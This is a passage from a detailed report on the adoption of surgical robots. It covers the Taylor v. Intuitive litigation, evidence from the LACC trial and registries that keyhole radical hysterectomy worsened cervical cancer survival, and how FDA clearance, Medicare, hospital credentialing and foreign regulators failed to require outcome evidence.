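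During the operation, Taylor's rectum tore. Bildsten switched to open surgery and a second surgeon repaired the tear, but Taylor then had respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection. He was left incontinent, with a colostomy bag, and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

Taylor sued, and his widow Josette continued the case. The surgeon, his practice and the hospital settled, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. The trial judge dismissed every claim against the company except failure to give adequate warnings, and in 2013 the jury found that it had warned Bildsten properly. Intuitive argued that warning the surgeon was enough. American courts generally let the maker of a medical product meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who can then explain the risks.

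In February 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, as the robot's buyer. The majority reasoned that a hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot and can't set sensible requirements for them without knowing the dangers. It compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do. The court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial under a stricter standard for judging the warnings.

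A dissenting justice, Barbara Madsen, agreed that Intuitive had to warn Harrison, but thought that only Harrison could sue if Intuitive failed to do so. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the decision an "unwarranted expansion" of the law. The objection has some merit, since Bildsten had the warnings and operated anyway. But a hospital with the same warnings could have forbidden a first solo operation on a patient like Taylor.

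Intuitive has also faced allegations that its sales staff pressed surgeons and hospitals to start quickly and keep training requirements low. In its opinion, the Supreme Court addressed warnings and did not examine these allegations. By then, Josette Taylor had dropped her argument that the company had a duty to train surgeons.

### Doesn't every new operation have a learning curve?

Defenders of the robot can reply that somebody has to be a surgeon's first patient. Open prostatectomy has a learning curve too, and so did laparoscopic gallbladder removal, which went through a worse learning period and is now standard. If surgeons had refused to put any patient at extra risk, neither operation would exist. The robot may even have made learning safer, because keyhole prostatectomy was so hard without it.

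In one French comparison in the review by Chahal and colleagues, surgeons' cancer control results leveled off after 100 operations with the robot and 350 without it. But the surgeons using the robot had each already done 250 laparoscopic prostatectomies, so their earlier experience may explain some of the difference.

Making an operation easier to learn can also increase the total harm if it attracts many more learners. Suppose that 50 surgeons would have taken up laparoscopic prostatectomy and each would have needed 250 cases to learn it, for a total of 12,500 operations done while learning. If the robot cuts the learning curve to 40 cases but attracts 500 surgeons, the total rises to 20,000. This may still be worthwhile, because more patients get a keyhole operation in the end.

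A trainee normally works beside a senior surgeon for years. The robot seems distinctive because so many of the people learning to use it were established surgeons, who trained on the job and could soon operate alone, as Bildsten did. Intuitive's chief medical officer told Managed Care that urologists had since moved most of this training into residencies, the years of supervised practice after medical school. Gynaecologists and general surgeons were then still learning on the job, repeating what urologists had done about seven years earlier.

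Competition probably made this worse, because a hospital that bought a robot to keep up with its neighbours needed its surgeons to learn to use it, even if they had few patients. The researchers who followed the two Brazilian surgeons recommend concentrating prostate cancer surgery in fewer places so that each surgeon gets more practice. Some patients would then have to travel further, and smaller hospitals would lose the patients they had bought their robots to attract.

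## Cervical cancer: keyhole surgery spread before a trial found worse survival

Cervical cancer provides the best evidence that patients died because surgeons adopted keyhole surgery too early. Surgical robots did much to spread keyhole surgery for this cancer, but the trial that found worse survival mostly tested keyhole surgery done without a robot.

A woman with a small tumour that hasn't spread beyond the cervix usually has a radical hysterectomy, in which the surgeon removes the womb, the tissue beside it and the top of the vagina. The operation cures more than 80% of patients. Surgeons traditionally did it through a large incision, but in 1992 a team reported the first laparoscopic (keyhole) version.

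### Why it looked safe

Over the next 25 years, many hospitals reported that women lost less blood, went home sooner and had fewer complications after keyhole surgery. Randomised trials in cancers of the womb, bowel and stomach found that patients survived about as well after keyhole surgery as after open surgery, and surgeons expected the same for cervical cancer. According to *Surgical Treatment for Early Cervical Cancer in the HPV Era*, American and European guidelines accepted keyhole surgery as an option based on retrospective studies, which look back through existing records.

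The robot made keyhole radical hysterectomy practical for many more surgeons. Melamed, Margul and colleagues (2018), in *Survival after Minimally Invasive Radical Hysterectomy for Early-Stage Cervical Cancer*, report that keyhole surgery's share of these operations in the United States rose from 1.8% in 2006 to 31.1% in 2010. About half of the women they studied from 2010 to 2013 had keyhole surgery, and surgeons used the robot for four fifths of those operations. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in only 1.3% of robotic operations, compared with 8.9% of keyhole operations done without the robot. Meyer (2024), in *Approach to radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*, reports that the keyhole share in a national registry of surgical quality had reached 75.3% by 2017.

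Few of the early studies set out to measure whether the cancer came back, and those that did tended to compare open operations from one decade with keyhole operations from the next, because most hospitals had switched from one method to the other. Pedro Ramirez, a cancer surgeon at MD Anderson in Houston, describes this flaw in The Cancer Letter's interview *Ramirez*. The later patients had smaller tumours and better scans, and those who needed further treatment got chemotherapy as well as radiation, so the later group should have done better than the earlier one. Surgeons were reassured when the studies found equal survival, but it could have meant that keyhole surgery was the worse treatment.

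The studies were also too small. One of the largest with long follow-up, which Melamed and colleagues discuss, compared 526 women and found no significant difference in deaths. The estimated death rate was 46% higher after keyhole surgery (a hazard ratio of 1.46), but only 23 women had died. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 3.4, so the result was compatible with anything from a 40% lower death rate after keyhole surgery to one 3.4 times as high.

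### The LACC trial

In 2008, Ramirez and others began a randomised trial called LACC (Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer), expecting to confirm that keyhole surgery was as good as open surgery. They assigned 319 women to keyhole surgery and 312 to open surgery (Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues, 2018, *Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*). Of the keyhole operations, 84.4% were laparoscopic and 15.6% robotic.

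LACC was a non-inferiority trial that compared the share of women alive and free of disease 4.5 years after keyhole and open surgery. The researchers would call keyhole surgery non-inferior if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a shortfall of 7.2 percentage points or more. They had assumed that 90% of women would be free of disease, so they were prepared to accept a rate as low as about 83% with keyhole surgery.

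D was −10.6, with an interval from −16.4 to −4.7. The lower end is far beyond the margin, so the trial failed to show non-inferiority. The upper end is below zero, which supports the stronger finding that keyhole surgery was worse. *LACC Trial* (Ramirez and Coleman, 2024) gives the final figures after longer follow-up.

| Outcome | Keyhole | Open | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
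| Free of disease at 4.5 years, first report | 86.0% | 96.5% | 3.74 (1.63–8.58) |
| Free of disease at 4.5 years, final report | 85.0% | 96.0% | 3.91 (2.02–7.58) |
| Alive at 3 years, first report | 93.8% | 99.0% | 6.00 (1.77–20.30) |
| Alive at 4.5 years, final report | 90.6% | 96.2% | 2.71 (1.32–5.59) |

The hazard ratio for death more than halved between the two reports. This drop isn't surprising, because the trial's safety committee had halted recruitment early, and trials stopped because a difference looks alarming tend to overestimate it. The final figures still imply one extra death within 4.5 years for every 18 women who had keyhole surgery.

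Unlike the first prostate trial, LACC started early, only two years after American surgeons began to adopt the keyhole operation in earnest, but took ten years to report. Cervical cancer is uncommon where screening is good, and 33 centres around the world together enrolled about 70 women a year. Some women refused to take part because their referring doctor had said keyhole surgery was better.

MD Anderson's *Minimally invasive surgery associated with worse survival for women with cervical cancer* discloses that Medtronic, which sells instruments for keyhole surgery, paid for part of the trial. Any bias from that funding would presumably have favoured keyhole surgery.

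### Deaths in American records

Melamed and colleagues published their study alongside LACC. They used a cancer registry to follow 2,461 American women who had a radical hysterectomy between 2010 and 2013, 1,225 of them by keyhole surgery.

To make the two groups comparable, the researchers estimated each woman's probability, p, of having keyhole surgery given her age, tumour, insurance, hospital and other recorded traits. They gave women who had keyhole surgery a weight of 1/p and women who had open surgery a weight of 1/(1 − p). If a woman's traits made keyhole surgery 80% likely but she had open surgery, she counted as five people, so that she also represented similar women who had keyhole surgery.

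After weighting, 9.1% of the keyhole group and 5.3% of the open group had died within four years. The hazard ratio was 1.65 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.22). The hazard ratio for robotic operations alone was 1.61, which was also statistically significant.

If the operation caused the whole difference, the number of additional deaths among the 1,225 women by four years was:

1,225 × (0.091 − 0.053) ≈ 47

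If the excess was the same for both keyhole methods, about 37 of these would have followed robotic operations. The estimate is rough, since the confidence interval for the hazard ratio allows anything from about 15 to 75 deaths. It may also be slightly high, because the percentages describe a weighted population whose tumours were a little worse than those of the women who had keyhole surgery. On the other hand, the registry covers only about 70% of new American cancer cases.

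The researchers also used a different set of registries to look at national relative survival, which adjusts for deaths from other causes. Four-year relative survival after radical hysterectomy was stable from 2000 to 2006. From 2006, when keyhole surgery began to spread, it fell by 0.8% a year.

This fall in survival is larger than the other result would predict. The keyhole share rose by 29 percentage points in four years. If each keyhole operation added 3.8 points to the risk of death, national survival should have dropped by about 1.1 points (0.29 × 3.8), or 0.3 a year. That is the lower end of the confidence interval for the fall, 0.3% to 1.4%. Chance may have exaggerated the drop, or something else may have worsened survival too, though Melamed and colleagues knew of no other change in treatment at the time. The first keyhole patients may also have fared especially badly because their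 surgeons were still learning.

### Was it the method or the surgeons?

Confounding is unlikely to explain the registry result, because the differences between the groups should have made keyhole surgery look safer than it was. The women who had keyhole surgery were richer and more often privately insured, and their tumours were smaller and less aggressive. Unrecorded risks such as smoking and HIV are more common among poorer women, who more often had open surgery. Confounding is also unlikely to explain the result of the LACC trial, which randomised patients.

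Critics of LACC have mostly attacked the quality of the surgery in the trial. Röseler, Wolff and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer*, note that a surgeon needed only ten earlier keyhole operations to take part. *The role of minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*, a joint statement by European societies for keyhole and robotic gynaecological surgery, says that surgeons also had to submit two unedited videos, but that nobody knows how strictly the organisers judged them. It points out that all the recurrences came from 14 of the 33 centres, which might mean that some centres operated badly.

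That clustering is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 297 women actually had keyhole surgery, an average of nine per centre. If the true recurrence rate were 10% everywhere, a centre with nine such patients would have a 39% chance of having no recurrences. In LACC, 58% of centres had none, which is more than 39%, but unequal centre sizes would raise the expected figure because small centres would nearly always have none.

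If keyhole surgery is safe only when surgeons are more skilled than those in LACC, it probably wasn't safe for many of the women who were having it. The LACC surgeons had at least passed some check, which is more than many hospitals required of surgeons taking up a new method.

A more specific possible cause is the uterine manipulator, an instrument that surgeons put through the cervix to move the womb during keyhole surgery. It may dislodge cancer cells, and the carbon dioxide used to inflate the abdomen may help those cells take hold. Cancer of the body of the womb usually stays enclosed during surgery, whereas a tumour on the cervix can lie exposed in the abdomen. This would explain why trials in womb cancer were a poor guide to cervical cancer. Ramirez cites a Korean study in which the cancer returned in 16% of women when surgeons detached the womb from inside the abdomen, and in 5% when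 they detached it through the vagina.

Ferrero, Barra and Vellone (2026), in *Beyond LACC*, review later evidence on such precautions. In SUCCOR, a retrospective European study of 693 women, the risk of recurrence was twice as high after keyhole surgery as after open surgery. The difference wasn't significant when surgeons didn't use a manipulator, but the hazard ratio was still 1.58, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 3.15. Calling the two equivalent on this evidence would repeat the mistake surgeons made with the small studies before LACC. A ten-year update found no significant difference overall, but it had fewer patients and the same risk of confounding. Ferrero and colleagues don't think either result justifies routine keyhole surgery.

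The objection most relevant to robots is that LACC hardly tested them. By 2018 most American keyhole operations for this cancer were robotic. Phillips's *For Early-Stage Cervical Cancer, Minimally Invasive Surgery Declining* mentions national studies from Sweden and Denmark that found no extra risk with the robot, but Melamed and colleagues did find extra risk among patients whose operations were mostly robotic. Nitecki, Ramirez and colleagues' *Survival after Minimally Invasive vs Open Radical Hysterectomy* (2020), a meta-analysis of 15 observational studies with 9,499 patients, found a 71% higher risk of recurrence and a 56% higher risk of death with keyhole surgery (summarised in The ASCO Post's *Higher Risk of Disease Recurrence and Death*). It found no clear sign that the harm was smaller in studies with more robotic operations. The robot might still be safer than laparoscopy, but the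 evidence leans against it.

### Why hospitals didn't notice

The results that surgeons could see within weeks were as good after keyhole surgery as after open surgery, or better.

| Measure | Keyhole | Open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood transfusion | 2.4% | 12.7% | Meyer |
| Minor complications | 12.4% | 22.7% | Meyer |
| Major complications | 6.5% | 6.7% | Meyer |
| Lymph nodes examined, average | 20.2 | 19.2 | Melamed and colleagues |
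| Cancer at the edge of the removed tissue | 5.0% | 4.4% | Melamed and colleagues |
| Dead within four years | 9.1% | 5.3% | Melamed and colleagues |

Needing fewer transfusions benefits patients, but it was a mistake to treat such measures as surrogates for the success of a cancer operation. A surrogate is reliable only if the treatment affects the final outcome mainly through it, and a woman's blood loss has little to do with whether stray cancer cells grow in her abdomen. Examining lymph nodes and tissue edges, which are much more closely related to the disease, didn't reveal the problem either. A surrogate can also make a treatment look worse than it is, as one did in rectal cancer.

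Deaths from a recurrence take years, which made this worse. When a new method has early benefits and late harms, the evidence will look favourable for the first few years even if everyone reports it honestly.

A single hospital could not realistically have detected the harm from its own results, even by waiting longer. Suppose a very busy centre did 100 keyhole operations. It would expect about nine deaths within four years, compared with about five at the open-surgery death rate. But even if keyhole surgery were no deadlier than open surgery, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing nine or more deaths. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 720 women in each group, or 1,440 in all. Ramirez estimates that surgeons in the whole United States do only 1,500 to 1,700 radical hysterectomies a year. A hospital doing 25 a year would need nearly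 60 years to reach 1,440.

Röseler and colleagues interviewed five experts at three large European centres after LACC, and none was aware of a significantly higher recurrence rate after keyhole surgery. The experts may well have been describing their experience accurately, but they could learn little from it about a difference of this size.

### How far surgeons went back

LACC's results became public at a conference in March 2018, seven months before they appeared in a journal. Matsuo, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2021) found in *Decreasing utilization of minimally invasive hysterectomy for cervical cancer* that keyhole surgery's share of these hysterectomies in American inpatient records fell from 55.2% in March to 35.5% in April and 17.9% by December. MD Anderson stopped offering the keyhole operation.

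Other data show a less complete reversal. The ASCO Post's *Effect of Publication of the LACC Trial* covers 283 American centres. *Trends in Early-Stage Cervical Cancer Management in the US* (Wolf, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the national cancer registry. *Analysis of the temporal changes in management of early-stage cervical cancer* (Steinkasserer, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) covers four German university hospitals.

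| Data | Keyhole share before | Keyhole share after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surgical quality registry | 75.3% (2017) | 11.4% (2022) | Meyer |
| US inpatient records | 55.2% (March 2018) | 17.9% (December 2018) | Matsuo and colleagues |
| US, 283 centres | 58.0% (from late 2015) | 42.9% (to March 2020) | The ASCO Post |
| US cancer registry | 67% (2016–17) | 35% (2019–20) | Wolf and colleagues |
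| Four German university hospitals | 66.5% (2014–18) | 50.0% (2019–24) | Steinkasserer and colleagues |

Some of the disagreement comes from which operations the researchers counted. Wolf and colleagues' percentages include simple hysterectomies, which remove less tissue and which LACC didn't test. Based on their figures, the keyhole share of radical hysterectomies alone fell from about 71% to 29%. The German total also includes smaller operations, which became more common, while keyhole radical hysterectomies fell from 102 to 47.

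In the study of 283 centres, the odds that a woman would have keyhole surgery fell by 73% at academic hospitals and by 19% at the others, though the smaller fall could have been chance. David Sheyn, who worked on the study, told Phillips that findings can take five or six years to reach community hospitals, and that surgeons who feel they get their best results with the robot may be slower to change. Academic hospitals also have more meetings where doctors from several specialties discuss a patient's treatment, so a surgeon there is more likely to have to defend an unusual choice. But Ferrero and colleagues cite a German survey in which 40% of gynaecological cancer centres were at first reluctant to switch, although they knew of LACC and respected it.

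Matsuo and colleagues found that after surgeons returned to open operations, complications around the time of surgery rose from 29.1% to 38.6% of patients, and the typical hospital stay rose from two days to three. Meyer found more minor complications but no increase in major ones. For most women, a better chance of survival seems worth the added complications and longer stay.

The quick American reversal shows that a randomised trial can change surgeons' habits even after a technology has become standard. But this was an easy case in some respects, because the outcome was death, surgeons still knew how to do the open operation, and a hospital that stopped using its robot for this rare operation could keep using it for everything else.

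### A trial of the robot itself

The first results of RACC, a European trial comparing robotic with open radical hysterectomy, came out in October 2026. Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026) reports that 900 women took part. Complications during the operation occurred in 5.7% of the robot group and 10.0% of the open group, but the difference was mainly in less serious ones. Within 30 days of surgery, 33.4% of the robot group and 34.8% of the open group had a complication. The two groups also had similar rates of serious complications, repeat operations and readmissions, and recovered about equally well.

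Even the short-term advantage of keyhole surgery mostly disappeared in a large randomised comparison. Confounding may have made keyhole surgery look better in the earlier studies, and open surgery has also improved. Ramirez says that with modern recovery programmes, women generally go home the day after an open radical hysterectomy. They used to stay four or five days.

RACC's researchers are still following patients to measure its primary outcome, survival without recurrence. If the cancer returns no more often after robotic surgery than after open surgery, the critics who said LACC did not test robotic surgery fairly will have been right, and some women since 2018 will have had a large incision unnecessarily. *ROCC/GOG-3043* (Leitao and Walker, 2025) describes an American trial that also compares robotic with open surgery. Its surgeons may not use manipulators that pass through the cervix,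 and they must contain the tumour and photograph how they did it. Ferrero and colleagues expect the trial's results by 2030.

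## Why regulators, insurers and the profession did not slow the robot

No American regulator or insurer made surgeons wait for a trial before adopting keyhole surgery for cervical cancer, and the surgeons who eventually ran one did so on their own initiative. The robot's other uses spread in much the same way. Several institutions had some power to slow its spread, but they mostly used that power to judge other things, such as whether the machine resembled an earlier one or how much it cost.

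### What 510(k) clearance establishes

The route takes its name from section 510(k) of the American law on food, drugs and medical devices. The manufacturer chooses a device that is already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and tries to show that its own device is substantially equivalent. FDA reviewers then work through roughly four questions:

1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, the manufacturer can't use this route.
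2. Does it have the same technological characteristics? If so, it is substantially equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, do the differences raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness? If so, the route is closed.
4. If they don't, do the manufacturer's data show that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate?

Because the standard is relative, a new device can reach the market without an outcome trial if nobody tested its predicate in one, and it can then serve as the predicate for the next device. Devices that the FDA considers high-risk instead need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. The FDA puts the da Vinci in a middle risk category, under a regulation titled "Endoscope and accessories". Most AI-enabled medical devices also come to market through 510(k).

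Clearance also has little effect on what surgeons do afterwards. The FDA controls what a manufacturer may sell and which uses it may promote, but American law leaves medical practice to doctors. Sheetz and colleagues note that surgeons can largely use the robot for any operation they think suitable. A surgeon doesn't have to ask the FDA before trying it on a new kind of operation, unless the surgeon is running a study that could put patients at significant risk.

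### The warning about cancer surgery

On 28 February 2019, nearly 18 years after clearing the da Vinci robot for prostate surgery, the FDA (2019) warned patients and doctors that it had not authorised robots for any cancer-related surgery. It added that their effect on survival compared with traditional surgery had not been established. The FDA said it knew from published research that surgeons were using robots for unauthorised purposes, such as mastectomy (removal of a breast).

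Urologists were by then using the robot for most prostatectomies, nearly all of them for cancer, but the FDA had cleared it only for removing the prostate, not for treating the cancer. The FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) explains the distinction. The agency had cleared robots for operations that cancer patients often have, including removal of the prostate, womb or colon, on the basis of 30 days of follow-up. It had never evaluated whether the cancer came back or how long patients lived.

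The FDA's warning came eleven months after surgeons learned the results of the cervical cancer trial. By then they had cut keyhole surgery's share of American inpatient operations for that cancer by about two thirds, so the FDA was following the profession. For other cancers, the warning only advised surgeons to get proper training and patients to ask about their surgeon's experience.

The Cancer Letter's *FDA tightens regulation of robotic devices in minimally invasive surgery for cancer* (2019) took the warning to mean that manufacturers might now have to study long-term cancer outcomes. Intuitive responded that surgeons had told the company they were confused about the warning's scope, and noted that the FDA had since clarified its position. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, when the FDA repeated the warning for mastectomy in 2021, Intuitive stressed that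 it didn't apply to other procedures, for which 30 days of follow-up was the established requirement.

The FDA has since looked at one cancer outcome for one operation. Intuitive announced that it could revise the da Vinci's label to state that the evidence for prostatectomy included overall survival. The survival data came from a retrospective study of insurance claims, so confounding may have distorted the results. For every other listed operation, the label still carries the caution that the evidence didn't include cancer outcomes.

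### The exception: mastectomy

The FDA did require trials for one operation, robotic nipple-sparing mastectomy, in which the surgeon removes the breast tissue but leaves the skin and nipple. The FDA considered it risky enough that anyone studying it needed an investigational device exemption, which permits the use of a device in a supervised study with safeguards such as rules for stopping early. The agency said that such studies must track recurrence and survival.

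Intuitive then ran a randomised trial of the da Vinci SP, a model that works through a single incision. On 15 December 2025, 112 days after receiving the application, the FDA cleared the machine for the operation. The predicate, the existing device used for comparison, was the same machine, unchanged and already cleared for surgery on the urinary tract, throat, chest and bowel. Intuitive supported the new use with a test on one cadaver and the trial's short-term results. The website Innolitics reproduces the clearance letter and the company's summary of its evidence.

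| | Robot | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 27 |
| Average time to remove the tissue, per breast | 128 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Women with a serious complication | 1 | 6 |
| Nipples preserved at 42 days | 100% | 93.5% |
| Cancerous breasts with a positive margin | 4 of 27 | 5 of 27 |

The complication figures are encouraging, but if the two methods were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The trial was also far too small to detect a difference in recurrence. If cancer returned within five years in 5% of women after open surgery and 10% after robotic surgery, a trial would need about 430 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard sample-size formula.

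The trial stopped enrolling women before it reached its planned size, when the FDA cleared the device (American Society of Breast Surgeons, 2026). More women would have entered if the FDA had waited. Researchers will still follow the existing participants for five years. By 2 February 2026, seven weeks after the clearance, the Mayo Clinic (2026) was publicising the operation as a new option for its patients.

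Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon's *Citizen Petition* (2026) asks the FDA to withdraw the robot's clearance for mastectomy until there is long-term evidence. The petitioners say the FDA took down its 2019 and 2021 warnings in 2024 without explanation, and argue that clearing a device in the middle of a trial weakens companies' incentive to run trials. They run a group that campaigns for safer medical devices, but their main complaint is hard to dismiss because the FDA itself had said that studies of robotic mastectomy needed to measure recurrence and survival.

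Removing the same tissue through a smaller incision may well not affect whether breast cancer returns, which would support the clearance. But surgeons thought the same about cervical cancer, and the short-term results looked good there too.

FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* makes a more general case against asking for cancer outcomes. It argues that a robot is a surgical tool, like a hand-held instrument, and that the FDA shouldn't treat either as if it were meant to provide a therapeutic benefit of its own. It adds that the 2021 warning cited no injured patients.

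The comparison with hand-held instruments is partly valid. The FDA doesn't ask scalpel makers for survival data, and a surgeon's skill probably matters more than the brand of instrument. But a scalpel rarely changes which operation a patient has, whereas a robot can, by making a keyhole method practical for surgeons who would otherwise make a large incision. The lack of reported injuries is also weak evidence of safety, because a doctor who finds that a cancer has returned three years after surgery has little reason to blame the robot and file a report.

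The FDA may now ask manufacturers for more. According to Kelly, its draft guidance of September 2026 covers clinical data, training and technical matters such as the delay between the surgeon's hand moving and the instrument responding. Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements and to answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The guidance concerns new submissions, but the FDA has already authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

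### Medicare paid the same with or without the robot

Medicare's policy of paying the same with or without a robot could have discouraged hospitals from buying one, since they had to cover the extra cost themselves. But Horn and colleagues point out that a robot could still be profitable if the hospital used it heavily, because Medicare tends to pay the average cost of an operation rather than the cost of doing one more.

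An invented example shows why. Suppose Medicare pays $12,000 for an operation. Each additional laparoscopic patient costs the hospital $7,500, and most of the rest goes towards buildings and salaried staff it must pay for regardless. The robot adds $1,600 in running costs per operation. The hospital therefore loses $1,600 by using the robot on a patient it would have treated anyway, but gains $2,900 if the robot attracts a patient who would have gone elsewhere.

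Medicare had little reason to object, because it paid no more for a robotic operation than for a laparoscopic one. Before hospital records had a code for robotic surgery, it often couldn't have told from a bill that a surgeon had used a robot. Medicare did pay for the additional prostatectomies that robots led to, but these were hard to see while the national total of these operations was falling.

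Medicare had a suitable tool called coverage with evidence development, under which it pays for an unproven treatment only if doctors enter their patients in a study or registry. It had used this for carotid stents, small tubes that hold open an artery in the neck. In 2020, two decades after the da Vinci came on the market, Sheetz and colleagues proposed doing the same for robotic surgery. A registry wouldn't have removed confounding, but it could have recorded each surgeon's experience and what happened to patients after they went home.

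### Laws against unnecessary purchases

Many American states have certificate-of-need laws, which require a hospital to get the state's permission for certain large investments by showing that the local population needs the new building or equipment. These laws are meant to stop hospitals from duplicating expensive services, so surgical robots would seem to be an obvious target.

Certificate-of-need laws, which require hospitals to get state approval for major purchases, typically apply only above a certain level of spending. Horn and colleagues report that the robot's price of about $2 million was too low to trigger them in most states. Yet the 1,093 hospitals in their sample that bought a robot would together have spent about $2.2 billion at that price, even if each bought only one.

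A lower threshold might have slowed the spread, and with fewer machines each surgeon would probably have had more practice. It would not necessarily have produced outcome evidence, because state officials would have considered whether the area needed another robot, not whether patients did better with one. It could also have protected the hospitals that bought first from competition with their neighbours.

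### Hospitals decided who could operate

American hospitals decide which kinds of operation each surgeon may do there. In a process called credentialing, the hospital reviews the surgeon's training and experience, and may require some supervised operations first. Credentialing was the most direct check on the robot because the hospital could refuse a specific surgeon or a specific use.

Hospitals had a conflict of interest in deciding which surgeons could use the robot. A hospital that had bought one needed enough operations to pay for it, and a strict training requirement meant fewer surgeons could use it. At the hospital in *Taylor v. Intuitive*, a surgeon could operate unsupervised after two supervised operations. If a hospital had required 20, surgeons might have taken their patients to a competitor that required two.

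Even hospitals that wanted to be careful had little to guide them. In *From Evaluation to Implementation*, Chen, Poon and colleagues (2026) write that hospitals often lack a structured way to evaluate robots, decide whether to adopt them and oversee their use. To create one, they consulted eleven groups of staff at Singapore General Hospital, which already used two makes of surgical robot. Each group discussed the questions and submitted a joint answer, and the researchers kept items that at least 70% of a group considered highly important. The final list had 417 items, on matters such as emergency plans, credentialing and the supply of instruments.

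The framework comes from a single hospital, and nobody has yet shown that using it improves decisions or patients' results. The eleven groups included the marketing department but no patients. A list of 417 items may also be too long for small hospitals, where surgeons get the least practice.

### Teaching hospitals adopted early and studied little

Teaching hospitals train new surgeons and employ many of the doctors who do research, so they were well placed to test the robot before others bought it. Makarov, Li and colleagues (2016) found that 45.5% of major teaching hospitals acquired a robot in the early phase of adoption, compared with 18.0% of minor teaching hospitals and 8.0% of non-teaching hospitals.

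Teaching hospitals' research didn't keep pace with the robot's spread. By 2008, around the time the United States was halfway through adopting robotic prostatectomy, only 24 published studies had compared its results with those of conventional surgery. Ten of these had more than minimal statistical power, meaning a reasonable chance of detecting a difference, and six involved more than one institution. Makarov and colleagues conclude that teaching hospitals fulfilled their mission to innovate but failed to produce the evidence that should have accompanied the innovation.

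Twenty-four studies in seven years might have been enough if they had been good. A single randomised trial shared among ten large hospitals would have been worth more than all of them. But each hospital would have had to give half of its willing patients open surgery while competitors advertised the robot, and many of those patients could have gone elsewhere. The hospitals would have borne most of the cost of a trial that benefited everyone.

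### Professional societies and courts

Professional societies could advise surgeons but rarely had the power to stop them. In 2007, two American societies for keyhole and robotic surgery, SAGES and MIRA, agreed on guidelines for training and credentialing but left hospitals to apply them. The main American organisation of gynaecologists went further in March 2013, when its president, James Breeden, encouraged women to separate the marketing from the facts and said there was no good evidence that robotic hysterectomy was even as good as the cheaper keyhole alternatives.

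By then hospitals had owned robots for years. A professional society is also made up of the surgeons whose work it would be restricting, and many of them had put a lot of time into learning the robot. They could easily agree on training standards, but were much less likely to call for surgeons to stop using the robot outside trials.

Courts could order compensation only after a patient had been injured and someone had sued. In the *Taylor* case, the ruling that Intuitive had to warn hospitals as well as surgeons came more than eight years after the operation. Even under that ruling, a manufacturer could give full warnings about a machine's known risks without ever having compared it with open surgery.

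### IDEAL: testing an operation in stages

Surgery had no equivalent of the sequence of trials for new drugs. In 2009, an international group of surgeons and research methodologists proposed one in *The Lancet*. They called it IDEAL, after its five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study.

| Stage | Who does the operation | What they should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | One surgeon or team, on the first few patients | A full report of each case, including failures |
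| Development | A few surgeons, still changing the technique | Results for every patient in order, with each change explained |
| Exploration | A larger group of surgeons, many still learning | A joint study that measures learning curves and settles which patients and outcomes a trial should include |
| Assessment | Surgeons who have learned the operation | A comparison with the standard treatment, preferably a randomised trial |
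| Long-term study | Surgeons in general | Registries that can reveal late or rare harms |

The exploration stage is the most useful part for the robot. Surgeons agree on a trial in advance and collect data while they learn, so that the trial can start when enough of them are ready but before they have made up their minds. If urologists had done this, they could have planned a prostate trial in about 2003. They enrolled the first patient in 2010.

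In practice, American urologists went from development straight to general use, and researchers did the assessment afterwards. IDEAL came too late to prevent this, since adoption in the United States had already passed the halfway point. Even if it had existed in 2000, it would have been only a recommendation, and surgeons could have skipped a stage without penalty unless an insurer, hospital or journal insisted on the evidence.

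### Did conditions elsewhere make a difference?

Other countries attached more conditions to the robot, but these were often late and weak. In England, the first da Vinci needed clearance only for its safety and specific purpose. It arrived in the NHS in 2000, at a London hospital (Maynou et al.). NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments, didn't publish guidance on robotic prostatectomy until 2014. By then surgeons were using the robot for well over half of prostatectomies.

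NICE set a minimum of 150 robotic prostatectomies a year, which it considered necessary for good value. Hospitals didn't have to comply, and nearly half of those with robots never reached it. Hospitals in both England and the United States were largely free to buy a robot. Maynou and colleagues contrast the independence of English hospitals with American certificate-of-need controls, but most of those controls didn't cover the robot.

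Japan's conditions had more force because they governed payment. Social health insurance covered robotic surgery only for specific operations, starting with removal of the prostate in 2012. It added removal of part of a kidney in 2016 and twelve more operations, including some for stomach and rectal cancer, in 2018. Until an operation was covered, patients generally had to pay for it themselves. This probably limited the use of robots for those operations, but it didn't stop hospitals from buying them. About two thirds of the hospitals that Funada and colleagues studied already had a robot in 2016. Covering one common operation was enough to get robots into most of these hospitals, and their surgeons were then ready to use the robots for whatever the insurance covered next.

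In April 2025, NICE tried conditional adoption by recommending 11 robotic systems for three years while researchers collect outcome data (*Cutting-edge robotic surgery gets green light as 11 systems are recommended*). Five were for soft tissue surgery, which includes the organ and hernia operations discussed so far, and six were for orthopaedic surgery.

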